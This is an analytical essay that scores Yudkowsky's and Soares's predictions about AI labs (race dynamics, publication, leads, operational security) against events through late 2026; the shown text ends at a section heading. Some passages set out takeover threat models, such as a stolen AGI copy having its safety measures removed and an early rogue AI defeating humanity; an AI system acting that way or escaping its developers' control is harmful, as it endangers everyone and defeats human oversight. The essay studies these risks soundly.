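# What Yudkowsky and other pessimists predicted about AI labs, compared with events since 2016

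## What the pessimists wrote about AI labs, and how it can be scored

Several companies, known in the field as labs, are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The best known are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Since 2017 a small group of writers has held that no lab works to the standard needed to build AGI safely, and that this is unlikely to change by default. These adequacy pessimists centre on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI in 2000, and Nate Soares set its strategy in 2017, when the main texts took shape. By then, both had spent years working on alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend.

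Most of the MIRI argument for catastrophe concerns machines that nobody has built, so nobody can check it yet. The part about AI labs can be checked against the labs' conduct, which is now on record for most of a decade. This is harder than it sounds because the pessimists mixed descriptions, demands and forecasts in the same paragraphs, and MIRI kept the most detailed of their texts private for four and a half years.

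### Why the conduct of a lab would matter

In its fundraising post of 1 December 2017, MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from a good long-run future. It argued that humanity would need a stable period in which to decide what such a future looks like. Before that, someone would have to end the "acute risk period", the years in which AGI could cause an existential catastrophe. MIRI expected this to take some new technology, which would come soonest from an early AGI system working on a small set of science and engineering tasks. Someone would therefore have to build a "minimal aligned AGI", which would be fully aligned but no more capable than those tasks required. Whoever built it would need a large enough lead over rivals to spend substantial time on safety.

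On this view, a great deal depends on one organisation, which needs a lead to have time for alignment and would lose that lead if its work leaked. A few months earlier, MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) had given another reason to care about the existing labs. MIRI's staff had come to expect AGI sooner than before, which left less time for important new players to arrive, so the current ones would have more influence on the outcome. MIRI held its low opinion of the labs while it was on good terms with OpenAI and working on a research project with DeepMind.

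In Yudkowsky's main scenario, the leading project spends at least a year with a system that it cannot yet align well enough for even one protective task. During that year, anyone with a copy of the code, even a single stolen one, could remove the safety measures, run the system at full power and destroy the world. He also guessed that leaked ideas alone would let a careless group build a lethal version with a tenth of the labour.

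How much a leak or a weak board matters depends on these premises. A reader who expects several labs to reach AGI gradually, with time to notice and correct mistakes, will think both matter much less than Yudkowsky did. That reader can still ask whether he was right about the leaks and the boards.

### The six dimensions of operational adequacy

*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) states the standard most fully. It began as an informal reply to an AI researcher who had asked Yudkowsky to list the qualities of a good project. He named six. The researcher also wanted to know what minimal, adequate and good performance would look like, so Yudkowsky sorted possible performance into grades. The lower grades were "token" and "improving", and the higher ones were "adequate" and "excellent". He said that he tends to see only two grades, adequate and not adequate,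 but was answering in the spirit of the question.

| Dimension | What the project needs | What Yudkowsky counted as adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Legal and practical control of the system by people fit to hold it | Everyone in command, including the whole board, understands how hard and dangerous alignment is; the board accepts that technical leaders have means ready to erase the disks |
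| Closure | The ability to keep code and ideas from being released | Everyone on the project agrees with secrecy, and staff see only what they need |
| Opsec (operational security) | Protection of code and secrets against theft | Major governments cannot steal the code unnoticed without unusual effort; staff pass clearance-style screening; the code runs in a guarded server room with no outside connection |
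| Common good commitment | A credible commitment to the welfare of people now and to a good long-term future | An explicit long-run moral goal, and moral humility that changes policy |
| Alignment mindset | Somebody who can originate deep alignment measures and has the power to impose them; a staff that expects the work to be terribly hard | That person leads the technical work with practically unlimited political capital |
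| Resources | Enough computing power, talent and unpublished insight to lead less cautious rivals by a year or more | A two-year lead over anyone else |

For example, a project earns "token" for common good commitment if its leaders do not openly praise dictatorship with themselves as dictator, if it does not answer directly to Trump or Putin, and if it makes vague remarks in favour of democracy and shared benefits. For "improving", the leaders must have spoken in favour of being nice to people and of eventually building a "nice intergalactic civilization", and they would release a cancer cure if they had one and could deploy it. "Adequate" requires an explicit commitment to something like coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an advanced AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. Leaders at this grade would also hold back from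 doing everything that seemed good to them, and their first aim would be to avoid destroying humanity themselves. This is the highest grade for common good commitment, because Yudkowsky gave an "excellent" grade only for command, opsec and resources. For resources he also added a final grade, "unrealistic", for a single worldwide project with no competitors.

He thought common good commitment was one of the easier dimensions to satisfy. It matters because, in the scenario above, whoever operates the first AGI could veto every later use of such systems, so the operators' values would decide a great deal. But the grades are awkward to score. Almost any company with a mission statement reaches "token". However decent its leaders, hardly any company would write a commitment to something like coherent extrapolated volition into its charter, because few people outside Yudkowsky's circle held that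 philosophy. A lab could therefore fail this grade for reasons that have little to do with ethics.

Alignment mindset raises the same difficulty more sharply. Yudkowsky took the idea from computer security and explained it in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue between a philanthropist and a security professional. A programmer with "ordinary paranoia" imagines somebody stealing the file of passwords, so she hides the file, or encrypts it and hides the key elsewhere. A programmer with the full security mindset doesn't want to assume that nobody can read the file, so she stores only a one-way hash of each password. The password can't easily be recovered from the hash, so a thief who reads the file still can't log in. The skill is to remove an assumption from the argument that the system is safe. In Yudkowsky's similar example about AI, a developer should build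 a system to suspend itself after a set amount of self-improvement until a person has checked the result, rather than guess how fast it might improve overnight.

In *Six Dimensions* Yudkowsky called the difficulty of this dimension "the real killer", because somebody weak in it has no clear instructions for improving that don't depend on particular people. He also warned that people with only ordinary paranoia may be unable to recognise the deeper skill in others. He wrote that a new project could essentially have enough of it only by trusting him or Soares, with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then working on his own approach, as a partial exception. That makes Yudkowsky one of about three people who can certify that somebody meets his standard. He may have been right about the shortage of talent, but an outsider cannot verify a failing grade on this dimension and has to use proxies,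 such as whether the safety staff had authority and whether they stayed.

He wrote that "there is no good guy group in AGI" and that a researcher who wanted to serve the common good had no project to join, nor any that was close to being joinable. He put DeepMind ahead of OpenAI on several dimensions but credited OpenAI with significantly better safety research, though he considered that research inapplicable to serious AGI. He guessed that "it might be possible to save the Earth" if DeepMind closed off and protected its research, somehow acquired the alignment mindset, and allowed a trustworthy command.

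MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), the sequel to the password dialogue, explains why Yudkowsky would give so little credit for partial progress. In it, Coral says that improvements multiply a project's odds of success. If the odds against success are 1,000,000 to 1, good advice might make success five times likelier and bring them to 200,000 to 1, but the chance of success still rounds to 0.0 per cent. The same sort of effort might raise a project that starts at 15 per cent to 30 or even 80 per cent. Yudkowsky placed both DeepMind and OpenAI at the bottom of this curve for alignment mindset.

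A lab that moves up from "token" to "improving" has changed its behaviour, perhaps at great expense, but that doesn't refute Yudkowsky's claim that no lab is adequate. A fair record therefore has to score whether the labs reached the standard separately from whether they moved towards it.

### Claims in the other texts

The sequel, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, makes more claims about organisations than any other public text of 2017, though it never mentions a lab. Amber has invested in a company that makes "merchant drones", machines that fly around buying and selling goods. Its leader, Mr. Topaz, plans to think about security after the prototype works, and Amber would like to give him an adviser. Coral replies that an adviser with little political capital, who must win an argument each time she wants something done carefully, will fail. She says the person with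 the security skill needs at least the standing of a cofounder, and that companies whose leaders lack the skill end up with "empty suits" who talk a lot about risk and safety. Mr. Topaz also worries that a competitor will get to market first and misuse the technology, which Coral considers a far more common fear than that one's own system will misbehave.

Coral also estimates that a careful project takes at least two years or 50% longer, whichever is less, than a careless one with the same tools and people. When Amber considers funding a safer competitor, Coral doubts that Amber could recognise the right person to lead it.

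Anyone who has followed the labs will see how the dialogues apply to them, but an allegory is hard to score because its author can later claim the correct predictions as being about AI and dismiss the wrong ones as being about drones. Yudkowsky did tie the dialogues to AGI. He presented the first as a development of his earlier writing on alignment and stepped out of character in it to discuss AGI directly. It seems fair to read Coral's remarks as expectations about AI projects, with somewhat less weight than direct predictions.

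MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. The essay begins with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, in which students filled out a questionnaire while the room slowly filled with smoke. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted. Students who were alone responded 75 per cent of the time, and students sitting with two actors who feigned indifference responded 10 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm's main use is social. Smoke under a door is better evidence of fire, but the alarm lets everybody know that everybody else knows, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expected no event to do the same for AGI before it was too late to help much.

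By late 2021 Yudkowsky had publicly stated some more concrete expectations about the labs. If AGI arrived in a world like that of 2021, he expected DeepMind to build it first and others to follow within a year or two, some of them with stolen code. He thought that if 150 people at a company knew the important ideas, they would leak them over drinks. He also expected researchers to keep publishing because it brought them status and pay. A fair scorer should include his more favourable view that at least some of the top people at DeepMind and Anthropic seemed like people who would rather coordinate than destroy the world. By his own account, his pessimism came chiefly from the technical difficulty of alignment, so even a perfect record of predicting lab conduct would bear on only part of it.

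Soares set out his own list in July 2022. Writing under his forum name, So8res (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, put the chance of ruin in the present generation's lifetime above 90 per cent and explained the figure by the number of things that would have to go right. Several lie inside the labs:

- The teams that first have access to AGI must care about alignment in the right ways.
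- The internal bureaucracy must be able to tell real alignment solutions from fake ones, very likely under immense social and time pressure.
- People inside must be able to spot dangerous warning signs, and may need a lot of standing with their colleagues to act on them.
- The team must not split in ways that carry AGI technology to other organisations.
- It must not leak the technology, or the insights that give it a lead.

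He also thought it very likely that, beyond conditions within any one lab, either a single organisation would need to be years ahead or all the leading ones would need to be cautious and avoid pressuring each other. He called it wishful thinking to hope that an alarming AI incident would alert people to the danger, and pointed to the response to COVID-19.

One commenter on the post, titotal, noted that Soares never stated as a premise that an early rogue AI would succeed in defeating humanity, though his figure depends on it. Another, RAB, complained that he had left out a plausible good path, in which warning shots lead to a huge effort to avert disaster. Soares had called the list a toy model and conceded that some items trade off against others. For example, a good enough technical solution might make good team dynamics unnecessary. The items that the list says we "need" may therefore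 not all be necessary.

### What was public, and when

Yudkowsky wrote *Six Dimensions* in November 2017, but MIRI did not publish it until 30 May 2022, with light editing and an introduction. Between those dates, OpenAI changed its legal form, some of its staff left to found Anthropic, and language models became much larger. Where the text matches these events, it does not count as a public forecast of them, because it was published afterwards.

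Selection is a bigger worry than forgery, because organisations hold many drafts and may prefer to publish the ones that have aged well. Rob Bensinger, who handled MIRI's communications and published the text in 2022, said in the comments that it had been on a list for release for years and that the staff had never managed a rewrite they were happy with. He said the reason for releasing it then was a general wish for more candour.

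Independent traces support the early date. In the strategy update earlier in 2017 MIRI had promised a write-up on "practical goals and guidelines for AGI projects". The fundraising post of 1 December then listed, in one sentence, what MIRI called a "strategically adequate" project: strong opsec, research closure, trustworthy command, a commitment to the common good, security mindset, requisite resources and heavy prioritisation of alignment work. Apart from the last item, these are the six dimensions in different wording. MIRI went on: "We do not believe that any project meeting all of these conditions currently exists". It added that it saw various ways for projects to get there. (When Bensinger quoted this passage in 2022, "strategically" had become "operationally". The change is harmless, but it is a reason to quote the original.)

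In a later comment under *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, MIRI explained "trustworthy command" as an arrangement in which everyone in charge understands the danger of alignment and non-technical leaders cannot interfere if technical leaders need to delete the code or abort the project. The comment mentions an announcement of 22 November 2018, so it was written on or after that date.

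The dates come out as follows.

| Claim | Public from |
|---|---|
| No event will serve as a fire alarm for AGI | October 2017 |
| Advisers without power fail; leaders fear rivals more than their own system (told about drones) | 26 November 2017 |
| The list of criteria, and the statement that no project meets them all | 1 December 2017 |
| What trustworthy command means for boards and managers | Late November 2018 at the earliest |
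| Publication and leaks will spread the key ideas; DeepMind is likely to be first | Late 2021 |
| The grades, the remarks on particular labs, and the claim that new projects will lack alignment mindset by default | 30 May 2022 (written November 2017) |
| Soares's list of what must go right inside labs | 27 July 2022 |

For events between November 2017 and May 2022, the detailed document is therefore good evidence of what Yudkowsky privately believed but weak evidence of forecasting skill. For later events, it counts fully as a forecast. The December 2017 statement is stronger evidence than its length suggests, because MIRI made it publicly before almost all the events it can be scored against.

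### Four kinds of claim

"No project meeting all of these conditions currently exists" is an assessment of the present. It can be true or false on the day of writing, but later events can't make it a successful prediction. MIRI can make such an assessment again, as Bensinger did for himself in 2022, when he wrote that no existing project was anywhere near adequacy on all the dimensions. If both assessments are correct, the situation lasted, but that doesn't show that anybody foresaw it.

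A forecast of default behaviour is a claim about what people will do unless something unusual intervenes. Yudkowsky's expectation about the alignment mindset of new projects is one example, as are most of Coral's remarks about Mr. Topaz. These claims are the most useful to test because outsiders can at least partly see the conduct they describe. But when a lab behaves better than expected, a defender can always say that something unusual happened, so a scorer has to decide beforehand what counts as unusual.

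Most of the material consists of requirements for success, such as that a project needs opsec or closure. These requirements are conditional. The opsec requirement, for example, means that if a project succeeds in building AGI safely, it will have had good opsec. Finding that a lab has poor opsec neither confirms nor refutes this, since no lab has yet succeeded or failed at building AGI safely. Only a lab that built safe AGI with poor opsec would refute it. MIRI explained in *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* that its numbered list was conditional in this way, describing what it would be least surprised to see given a good outcome.

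A claim that labs need good opsec becomes a forecast only when someone adds that none will have it. Finding poor opsec at every lab would confirm the added prediction, but it would leave open whether opsec was necessary. This is easy to miss in a retrospective, where a list of things the labs lack can look like evidence that the pessimists were right about what labs need.

The added sentence is often an anti-prediction, a forecast that one specific and demanding outcome will not happen, with no forecast of what will happen instead. "No lab will be adequate on all six dimensions" is the clearest example. Such claims are easy to get right. An optimist might give a certain lab a 70 per cent chance of adequacy on each dimension and treat the six as independent. The lab's chance of adequacy on all six would then be about 12 per cent (0.7 to the sixth power), so even the optimist would expect it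 to fail overall, with 88 per cent confidence. In reality the dimensions are correlated, as Soares said of his own list, because a competent organisation tends to be competent at several things. The correlation makes the anti-prediction somewhat less likely to come true, but it remains likely enough that a forecaster deserves little credit for getting it right.

### Verdicts, and the rival view

Each claim in the cases receives one of four verdicts.

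- **Borne out:** the labs acted as the claim implied in every part that matters.
- **Partly borne out:** the claim held for some labs or some years, or its direction was right and its extent wrong.
- **Not borne out:** the labs acted otherwise, with no stretching of words needed to see it.
- **Not scorable:** the claim is too vague, or depends on facts nobody outside can observe, or waits on AGI itself.

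The last verdict has to be available because some grades can hardly be scored any other way. One requirement, for example, is that major governments cannot steal code unnoticed. Such a theft would leave no public trace, so years without a reported theft prove little, though public evidence about a lab's defences can help.

A claim may be borne out and still tell us nothing special about the person who made it. The obvious competitor here is the commercial baseline: labs behave like ordinary companies under competition, and one needs no view about AGI to predict them. Somebody who had only read the history of software or pharmaceuticals might have expected hurried releases, internal quarrels over caution and boards that defer to successful chief executives. If that person would have been just as confident of an event as Yudkowsky was, the event gives no reason to prefer him. The second test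 is therefore whether a rival view expected the same thing, and the likelihood ratio expresses the answer:

Likelihood ratio = P(event, if the pessimists' view is right) ÷ P(event, if the rival view is right)

At 1 the event is neutral. Above 1 it favours the pessimists, and below 1 it favours the rival. The optimist of the previous passage gave 88 per cent to overall failure, and a pessimist might have given 99. Dividing one by the other yields 1.125, which should hardly move anybody. An event to which the pessimists gave 60 per cent and the rival only 15 yields 4, and that is worth having. (The figures are illustrations.)

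The pessimists almost never put numbers on how labs would behave. Soares's 90 per cent is a probability of ruin and can't be used as a forecast about boards or security, so readers have to estimate the probabilities in each ratio from the texts, and their estimates will differ. They also can't simply multiply the ratios for many events together, because the same competitive pressure may lie behind a rushed release, a resignation and a broken promise in the same year. Counting those as three separate confirmations would exaggerate the evidence.

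The claims tested here are that openness would contribute to a race, secrets would leak, safety staff would lack power, boards would fail to control their labs, new labs would fall short by default, labs would abandon promises of caution under pressure, and warnings would not make labs stop.

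## OpenAI's founding, open publication and the race among labs

By 2017 Yudkowsky thought that the race to build AGI had already begun, and he blamed Elon Musk for it. As he understood it, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had been trying to build an adequate lead in resources until Musk "started an openness fad and an arms race". Musk had helped to found OpenAI in December 2015, and Yudkowsky believed that Musk wanted at the time to open-source even superhuman AI. Yudkowsky's remark makes claims about racing, about publication and about who caused both, and some of these have held up better than others.

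Much of what people now call the AI race happened after MIRI published the text in May 2022, so the text can be judged as a forecast of those events. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022.

Yudkowsky's standard called for a lead of one to two years, and he added that it should not be obvious that competitors could catch up even if they tried. DeepMind, with its "great mass of superior people and unshared tools", was his obvious candidate. Anybody else would have to overtake DeepMind, merge with it or persuade Hassabis to keep more of his research private. Soares, writing as So8res in 2022, said that a large lead might give a team three years to work out alignment after reaching AGI, and a smaller one six months. If no single lab had years to itself, he wanted rivals to be cautious enough not to rush each other.

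The record can show whether any lab has had such a lead, and whether the rivals have left each other alone.

### From a nonprofit to a race

OpenAI introduced itself on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit that would "build value for everyone rather than shareholders". Its founders, including Musk and Sam Altman, hoped it would become a leading research institution and put a good outcome for all above its own interest.

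OpenAI remained a pure nonprofit for a little over three years. Large models cost more to train than donors were likely to give, so in March 2019 it set up a for-profit arm that could take money from investors. It capped the first investors' returns at a hundred times their investment and left the nonprofit's board in control. Microsoft put in $1 billion that July. *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024) describes the safeguards in this structure. Most of the board had no financial stake, and the board could declare that OpenAI had attained AGI, after which Microsoft would have no further right to its technology. On paper, the investors' claims would end at about the point where Yudkowsky expected the danger to begin, but until then OpenAI had a partner that wanted products.

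OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google had shown a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, in May 2021 but had not put it on general release, partly because it feared for its reputation. In December *The New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". In January the newspaper reported that Google was reconsidering how much risk it would accept in releasing such systems and planned to speed up its reviews. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. The same week Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told *The Verge* that he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google dance. Microsoft was clearly applying the kind of competitive pressure that Soares had hoped labs would avoid.

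In April 2023 Google merged its other main AI group, Google Brain, with DeepMind and put Hassabis in charge. Yudkowsky had listed a merger with DeepMind as one route to an adequate lead, but the combined group did not pull away from its rivals.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 as an open-weight model, so anyone could download its weights, the numbers learned in training, and run it. The release alarmed investors, and Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day. Altman welcomed the competition and said that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. The alarm seems to have exceeded the commercial threat. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. They contrast it with GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two Chinese models from summer 2026 that can do many of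 the coding tasks that Anthropic earns its money from.

Safety testing got shorter over the same period. *The Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that staff and outside testers now had days to evaluate new OpenAI models, down from months. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4. Both newspapers relied largely on unnamed sources, who attributed the change to competition. OpenAI denied cutting corners and said that automation had made its tests more efficient. That may well be true, but one person who had tested GPT-4 told the *Financial Times* that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

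The pace had not slowed by the end of 2026. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI within ten days of each other. Anthropic released its model first, on 9 November. Forlini's *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (2026) describes it as priced 20 per cent below OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, during a price war and when Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Eight days later OpenAI released a successor to Astra at the same price as Anthropic's new model.

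### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each model that topped the index on release, Epoch counted the days until a better one came out. GPT-4, released on 14 March 2023, led for 352 days. Seventeen models then held first place between February 2024 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

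The leads are somewhat longer when counted by lab rather than by model. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times, but some of those changes were between models from the same lab. OpenAI's o1-mini, for instance, led for 96 days until o1 replaced it, so OpenAI was ahead for 194 days in a row. Globaia, a website that charts a later edition of Epoch's data, counts 12 changes from one lab to another since GPT-4.

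Some of the changes are also too small to mean much, because Epoch AI counts any rise in the score. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 153.4. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, released 23 days later, scored 154.7, but each score is uncertain by several points. The index also can't cover unreleased models, so a lab may be further ahead than its public releases suggest.

None of these corrections produces a two-year lead. OpenAI came closest to Yudkowsky's minimum with GPT-4, whose lead fell 13 days short of a year, and several competitors caught up once they tried. DeepMind does not appear among the six longest leads that Epoch lists, but it remains a strong competitor. In November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to take first place on a different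 index, run by Artificial Analysis. Hong (2026) notes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the top two models on Epoch's own index are now Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

The gap between the best models and open-weight models, which anyone can download, matters as much for Yudkowsky's argument, because he feared what careless groups would do with the technology. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model in the world had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher than the model it was catching up with.

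Others have since estimated how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, used data from METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports the result and adds that Mozilla campaigns for open models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only computer security skills. The newest figures are in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which counts the days open-weight models took to match the leading closed models' earlier scores.

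| Source | What it compares | Date of the data | Delay of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Overall capability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Overall capability | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average (6 on the stricter test) |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Length of tasks completed | To 1 September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | Computer security | 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
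| Raschka | Earlier frontier scores | 3 December 2026 | 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro), 177 days (Amazon Ergo) |

The true gap may be wider than most of these numbers. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. Someone who can download a model may also lack the hardware to run it. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and according to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla's recommended setup for it needs 64 or more specialised chips. A terrorist cell would struggle to run it, though a government or a mid-sized company could.

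If AGI arrived under the conditions of 2026, a rival lab would probably have its own version within weeks or months, and an open-weight copy might follow within six months, while Yudkowsky's careful project needs a year. The prediction that the labs would race has come true. So has the weaker expectation, which can be read into both texts, that nobody would get the lead or the mutual restraint that safety supposedly required. It is still unclear whether that lead is necessary, and a lab could still pull ahead later, for example by using its own models to speed up research. In late 2021, Yudkowsky expected that DeepMind would probably be first to AGI. That prediction cannot be scored until somebody builds AGI, though DeepMind's position since then has made it less likely to come true.

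### Closed labs and open weights

OpenAI's founding statement gave Yudkowsky some cause for his worry about openness. OpenAI said that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and that it would share any patents with the world. But as early as January 2016, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, wrote privately to Musk that it would make sense to become less open as they came closer to building AI, and Musk agreed. This exchange counts against Yudkowsky's picture of Musk as someone who would give away a superhuman system, though Yudkowsky could not have known about it in 2017, because OpenAI published it only in 2024, after Musk had sued the company. In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI said publicly that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing.

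The first well-known case followed in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs on almost any subject. OpenAI released only a small version at first because it feared misuse, such as the mass production of fake news. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Two recent graduates of Brown University had already published their own copy of the full model six months after the announcement, using about $50,000 worth of free computing time to train it.

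In 2020, OpenAI described GPT-3's design in a paper but kept the weights private and sold access to the model. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it also withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. Sutskever told *The Verge* that competition was the more important reason at the time, although he expected safety to matter more later. He also said that the company's early openness had been a mistake.

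Google also restricted publication. *The Washington Post* reported that in February 2023 Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told his staff that Google would now publish papers only after it had turned the work into products. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and had made it harder to get any paper approved. Researchers there now have to make the case for publishing. By contrast, under the "token" level of closure that Yudkowsky described in 2017, staff who wanted to keep a discovery quiet could do so at moderate personal sacrifice, while a colleague objected that somebody else would publish the same idea in six months anyway.

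The leading labs have therefore moved well past "token", but they have not clearly reached the next grade, "improving". That grade requires a group within the lab that keeps secrets because alignment needs a long lead, and the reported reasons at Google and OpenAI were mostly commercial. The motive matters because a company that keeps secrets for profit may publish them when publishing becomes more profitable. After DeepSeek's success, Altman said that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open models, and in August 2025 the company released the weights of gpt-oss, a pair of models weaker than its best. A six-month embargo is also only half the shortest lead that Yudkowsky thought safe.

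Other companies meanwhile began releasing models more openly. Meta let researchers apply for its first Llama model in February 2023, and somebody leaked it within about a week. Meta released Llama 2 for commercial use that July. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese article on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, reports that nearly all of the largest and most capable open-weight models of 2026 come from China. Chinese models' share of business use on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many models, reportedly rose from 4.5 per cent in early 2025 to 63 per cent in July 2026. OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around for price, so this is weak evidence about the whole market. Closed models still took 96 per cent of the revenue on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, according to Tom's Hardware.

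RedMonk also explains this openness mostly by commercial motives. Nvidia gives models away to sell chips, Alibaba and Google do so to attract cloud customers, and Meta can fund a model from its advertising income. The Chinese government, which wants to lead the world in AI by 2030, supports several of the Chinese developers. Companies become less open when the business case weakens. Meta kept its Muse Spark model of April 2026 closed, and Moonshot AI attached stricter licence terms to Kimi K3 than to its predecessor. According to @IT, companies now take longer to release weights after announcing a model, more for commercial reasons than to review safety.

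In late July 2026, days after Kimi K3's release, the White House hinted that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, responded by publicising an open letter against restrictions on open models. OpenAI and Google signed it the next day, although both keep their best models closed.

On openness the verdict is partly borne out. Capable models did spread to anybody with enough hardware, which is close to what Yudkowsky feared from an "openness fad". But he had worried most about the leaders, and in late 2021 he still expected researchers to go on publishing. At the leading labs their employers stopped much of it within about two years. (He might reply that a fad is something that passes. He gave no sign in the text of expecting this one to.)

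Publishing less research has not visibly slowed the race, either. Yudkowsky had advised DeepMind to keep more of its research private to preserve its lead. The leading labs have published far less since 2023, yet first place on Epoch's index has changed far more often than during GPT-4's year at the top. Researchers move between labs, and the labs all buy similar chips and can learn a good deal from using each other's products. Perhaps the leads would have been even shorter without secrecy, or perhaps the labs became secretive too late, after the essential ideas were public. Either way, commercial secrecy alone did not give any lab the time the pessimists wanted.

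### Whether the race needed OpenAI

The case for blaming OpenAI rests mainly on ChatGPT. Google had the technology but was holding it back, and it changed its plans within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. Without that launch, Google would have had little reason to hurry. OpenAI had also committed earlier and more heavily than DeepMind to making language models larger, and the success of GPT-3 showed everyone else that this approach worked. Former OpenAI employees founded one of its current rivals, Anthropic, and Musk founded another, xAI, after falling out with his OpenAI co-founders.

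But on the day OpenAI was founded, Fortune (2015) reported that much AI research already took place inside Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu, or at universities close to such companies, and that these researchers often shared their work in papers. OpenAI therefore cannot have started the habit of publishing, though it may have strengthened it. The most important paper of the following years was Google's 2017 description of the transformer, the design behind all the language models mentioned here. Google published it as a matter of routine, and OpenAI used the design for GPT-2.

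DeepMind's lead helped cause the competition. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk, in an email that became public in Musk's lawsuit, that people would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. If one company's strong lead frightened these two men into starting a rival, it would probably have frightened someone else eventually, perhaps a government. This is a problem for Yudkowsky's plan as well as for his account of the history. He wanted one project to be years ahead, and he hoped that others would accept this or fail to catch up. The only project that looked like a candidate provoked a well-funded competitor within two years of its sale to Google.

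Musk is also an odd choice as the main culprit. He left OpenAI's board in February 2018, before it created its for-profit arm, took Microsoft's money or released ChatGPT. In December 2018 he wrote to OpenAI's leaders that he saw no chance of it being relevant next to DeepMind without a dramatic change in resources and execution. If he was right, the founding of OpenAI had not yet produced a race that DeepMind could lose. The 2019 funding, which was the work of Altman and Microsoft, did more to produce one.

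The causal claim about OpenAI can't strictly be scored, because nobody can observe the same decade without the company. The evidence fits a modest version of the claim, in which OpenAI brought the race forward by perhaps a few years and made it more public. It counts against the stronger version, in which DeepMind would otherwise have kept a long and quiet lead, because too many large companies had the money, the researchers and a reason to compete, and the key ideas had been published.

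The commercial baseline predicts this part of the record well. Salib ended his article of May 2024 by suggesting that OpenAI was perhaps "simply beginning to act like a normal company". Someone who had expected that from the start would have predicted the rushed launches and price cuts, and would have been as confident of a race as Yudkowsky was. The race therefore gives a likelihood ratio close to 1. That person would have predicted the decline in open publication better than Yudkowsky did, because companies usually stop giving away research once it becomes valuable, so the ratio there is below 1. If the chance that the leading labs would stop publishing their main results was 80 per cent on the commercial view and 40 per cent on Yudkowsky's (both figures are guesses), the ratio would be 0.5, which is modest evidence against his view.

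## Security against theft and leaks

A lab that stops publishing can still lose its work to a thief or a careless employee. Yudkowsky graded protection against this separately, under opsec (operational security), and these grades are the most concrete in *Six Dimensions*. A project earns "token" if random people can't wander through the building. It earns "improving" if it encrypts its files, has the staff on the secret parts sign non-disclosure agreements, and can keep the work safe from an amateur thief, such as someone's little brother.

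The "adequate" grade is far above that, with clearance-style screening and a guarded, isolated server room. Yudkowsky wrote that a major government should need a "nonroutine effort" to steal the work unnoticed, and he specified that "AGI code is not running on AWS", Amazon's cloud service. "Excellent" means military-grade security. He doubted that a project could get this without doing harm, because any organization able to provide it would probably not be fit to command an AGI.

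### Why a leak would be fatal, and what a thief would take

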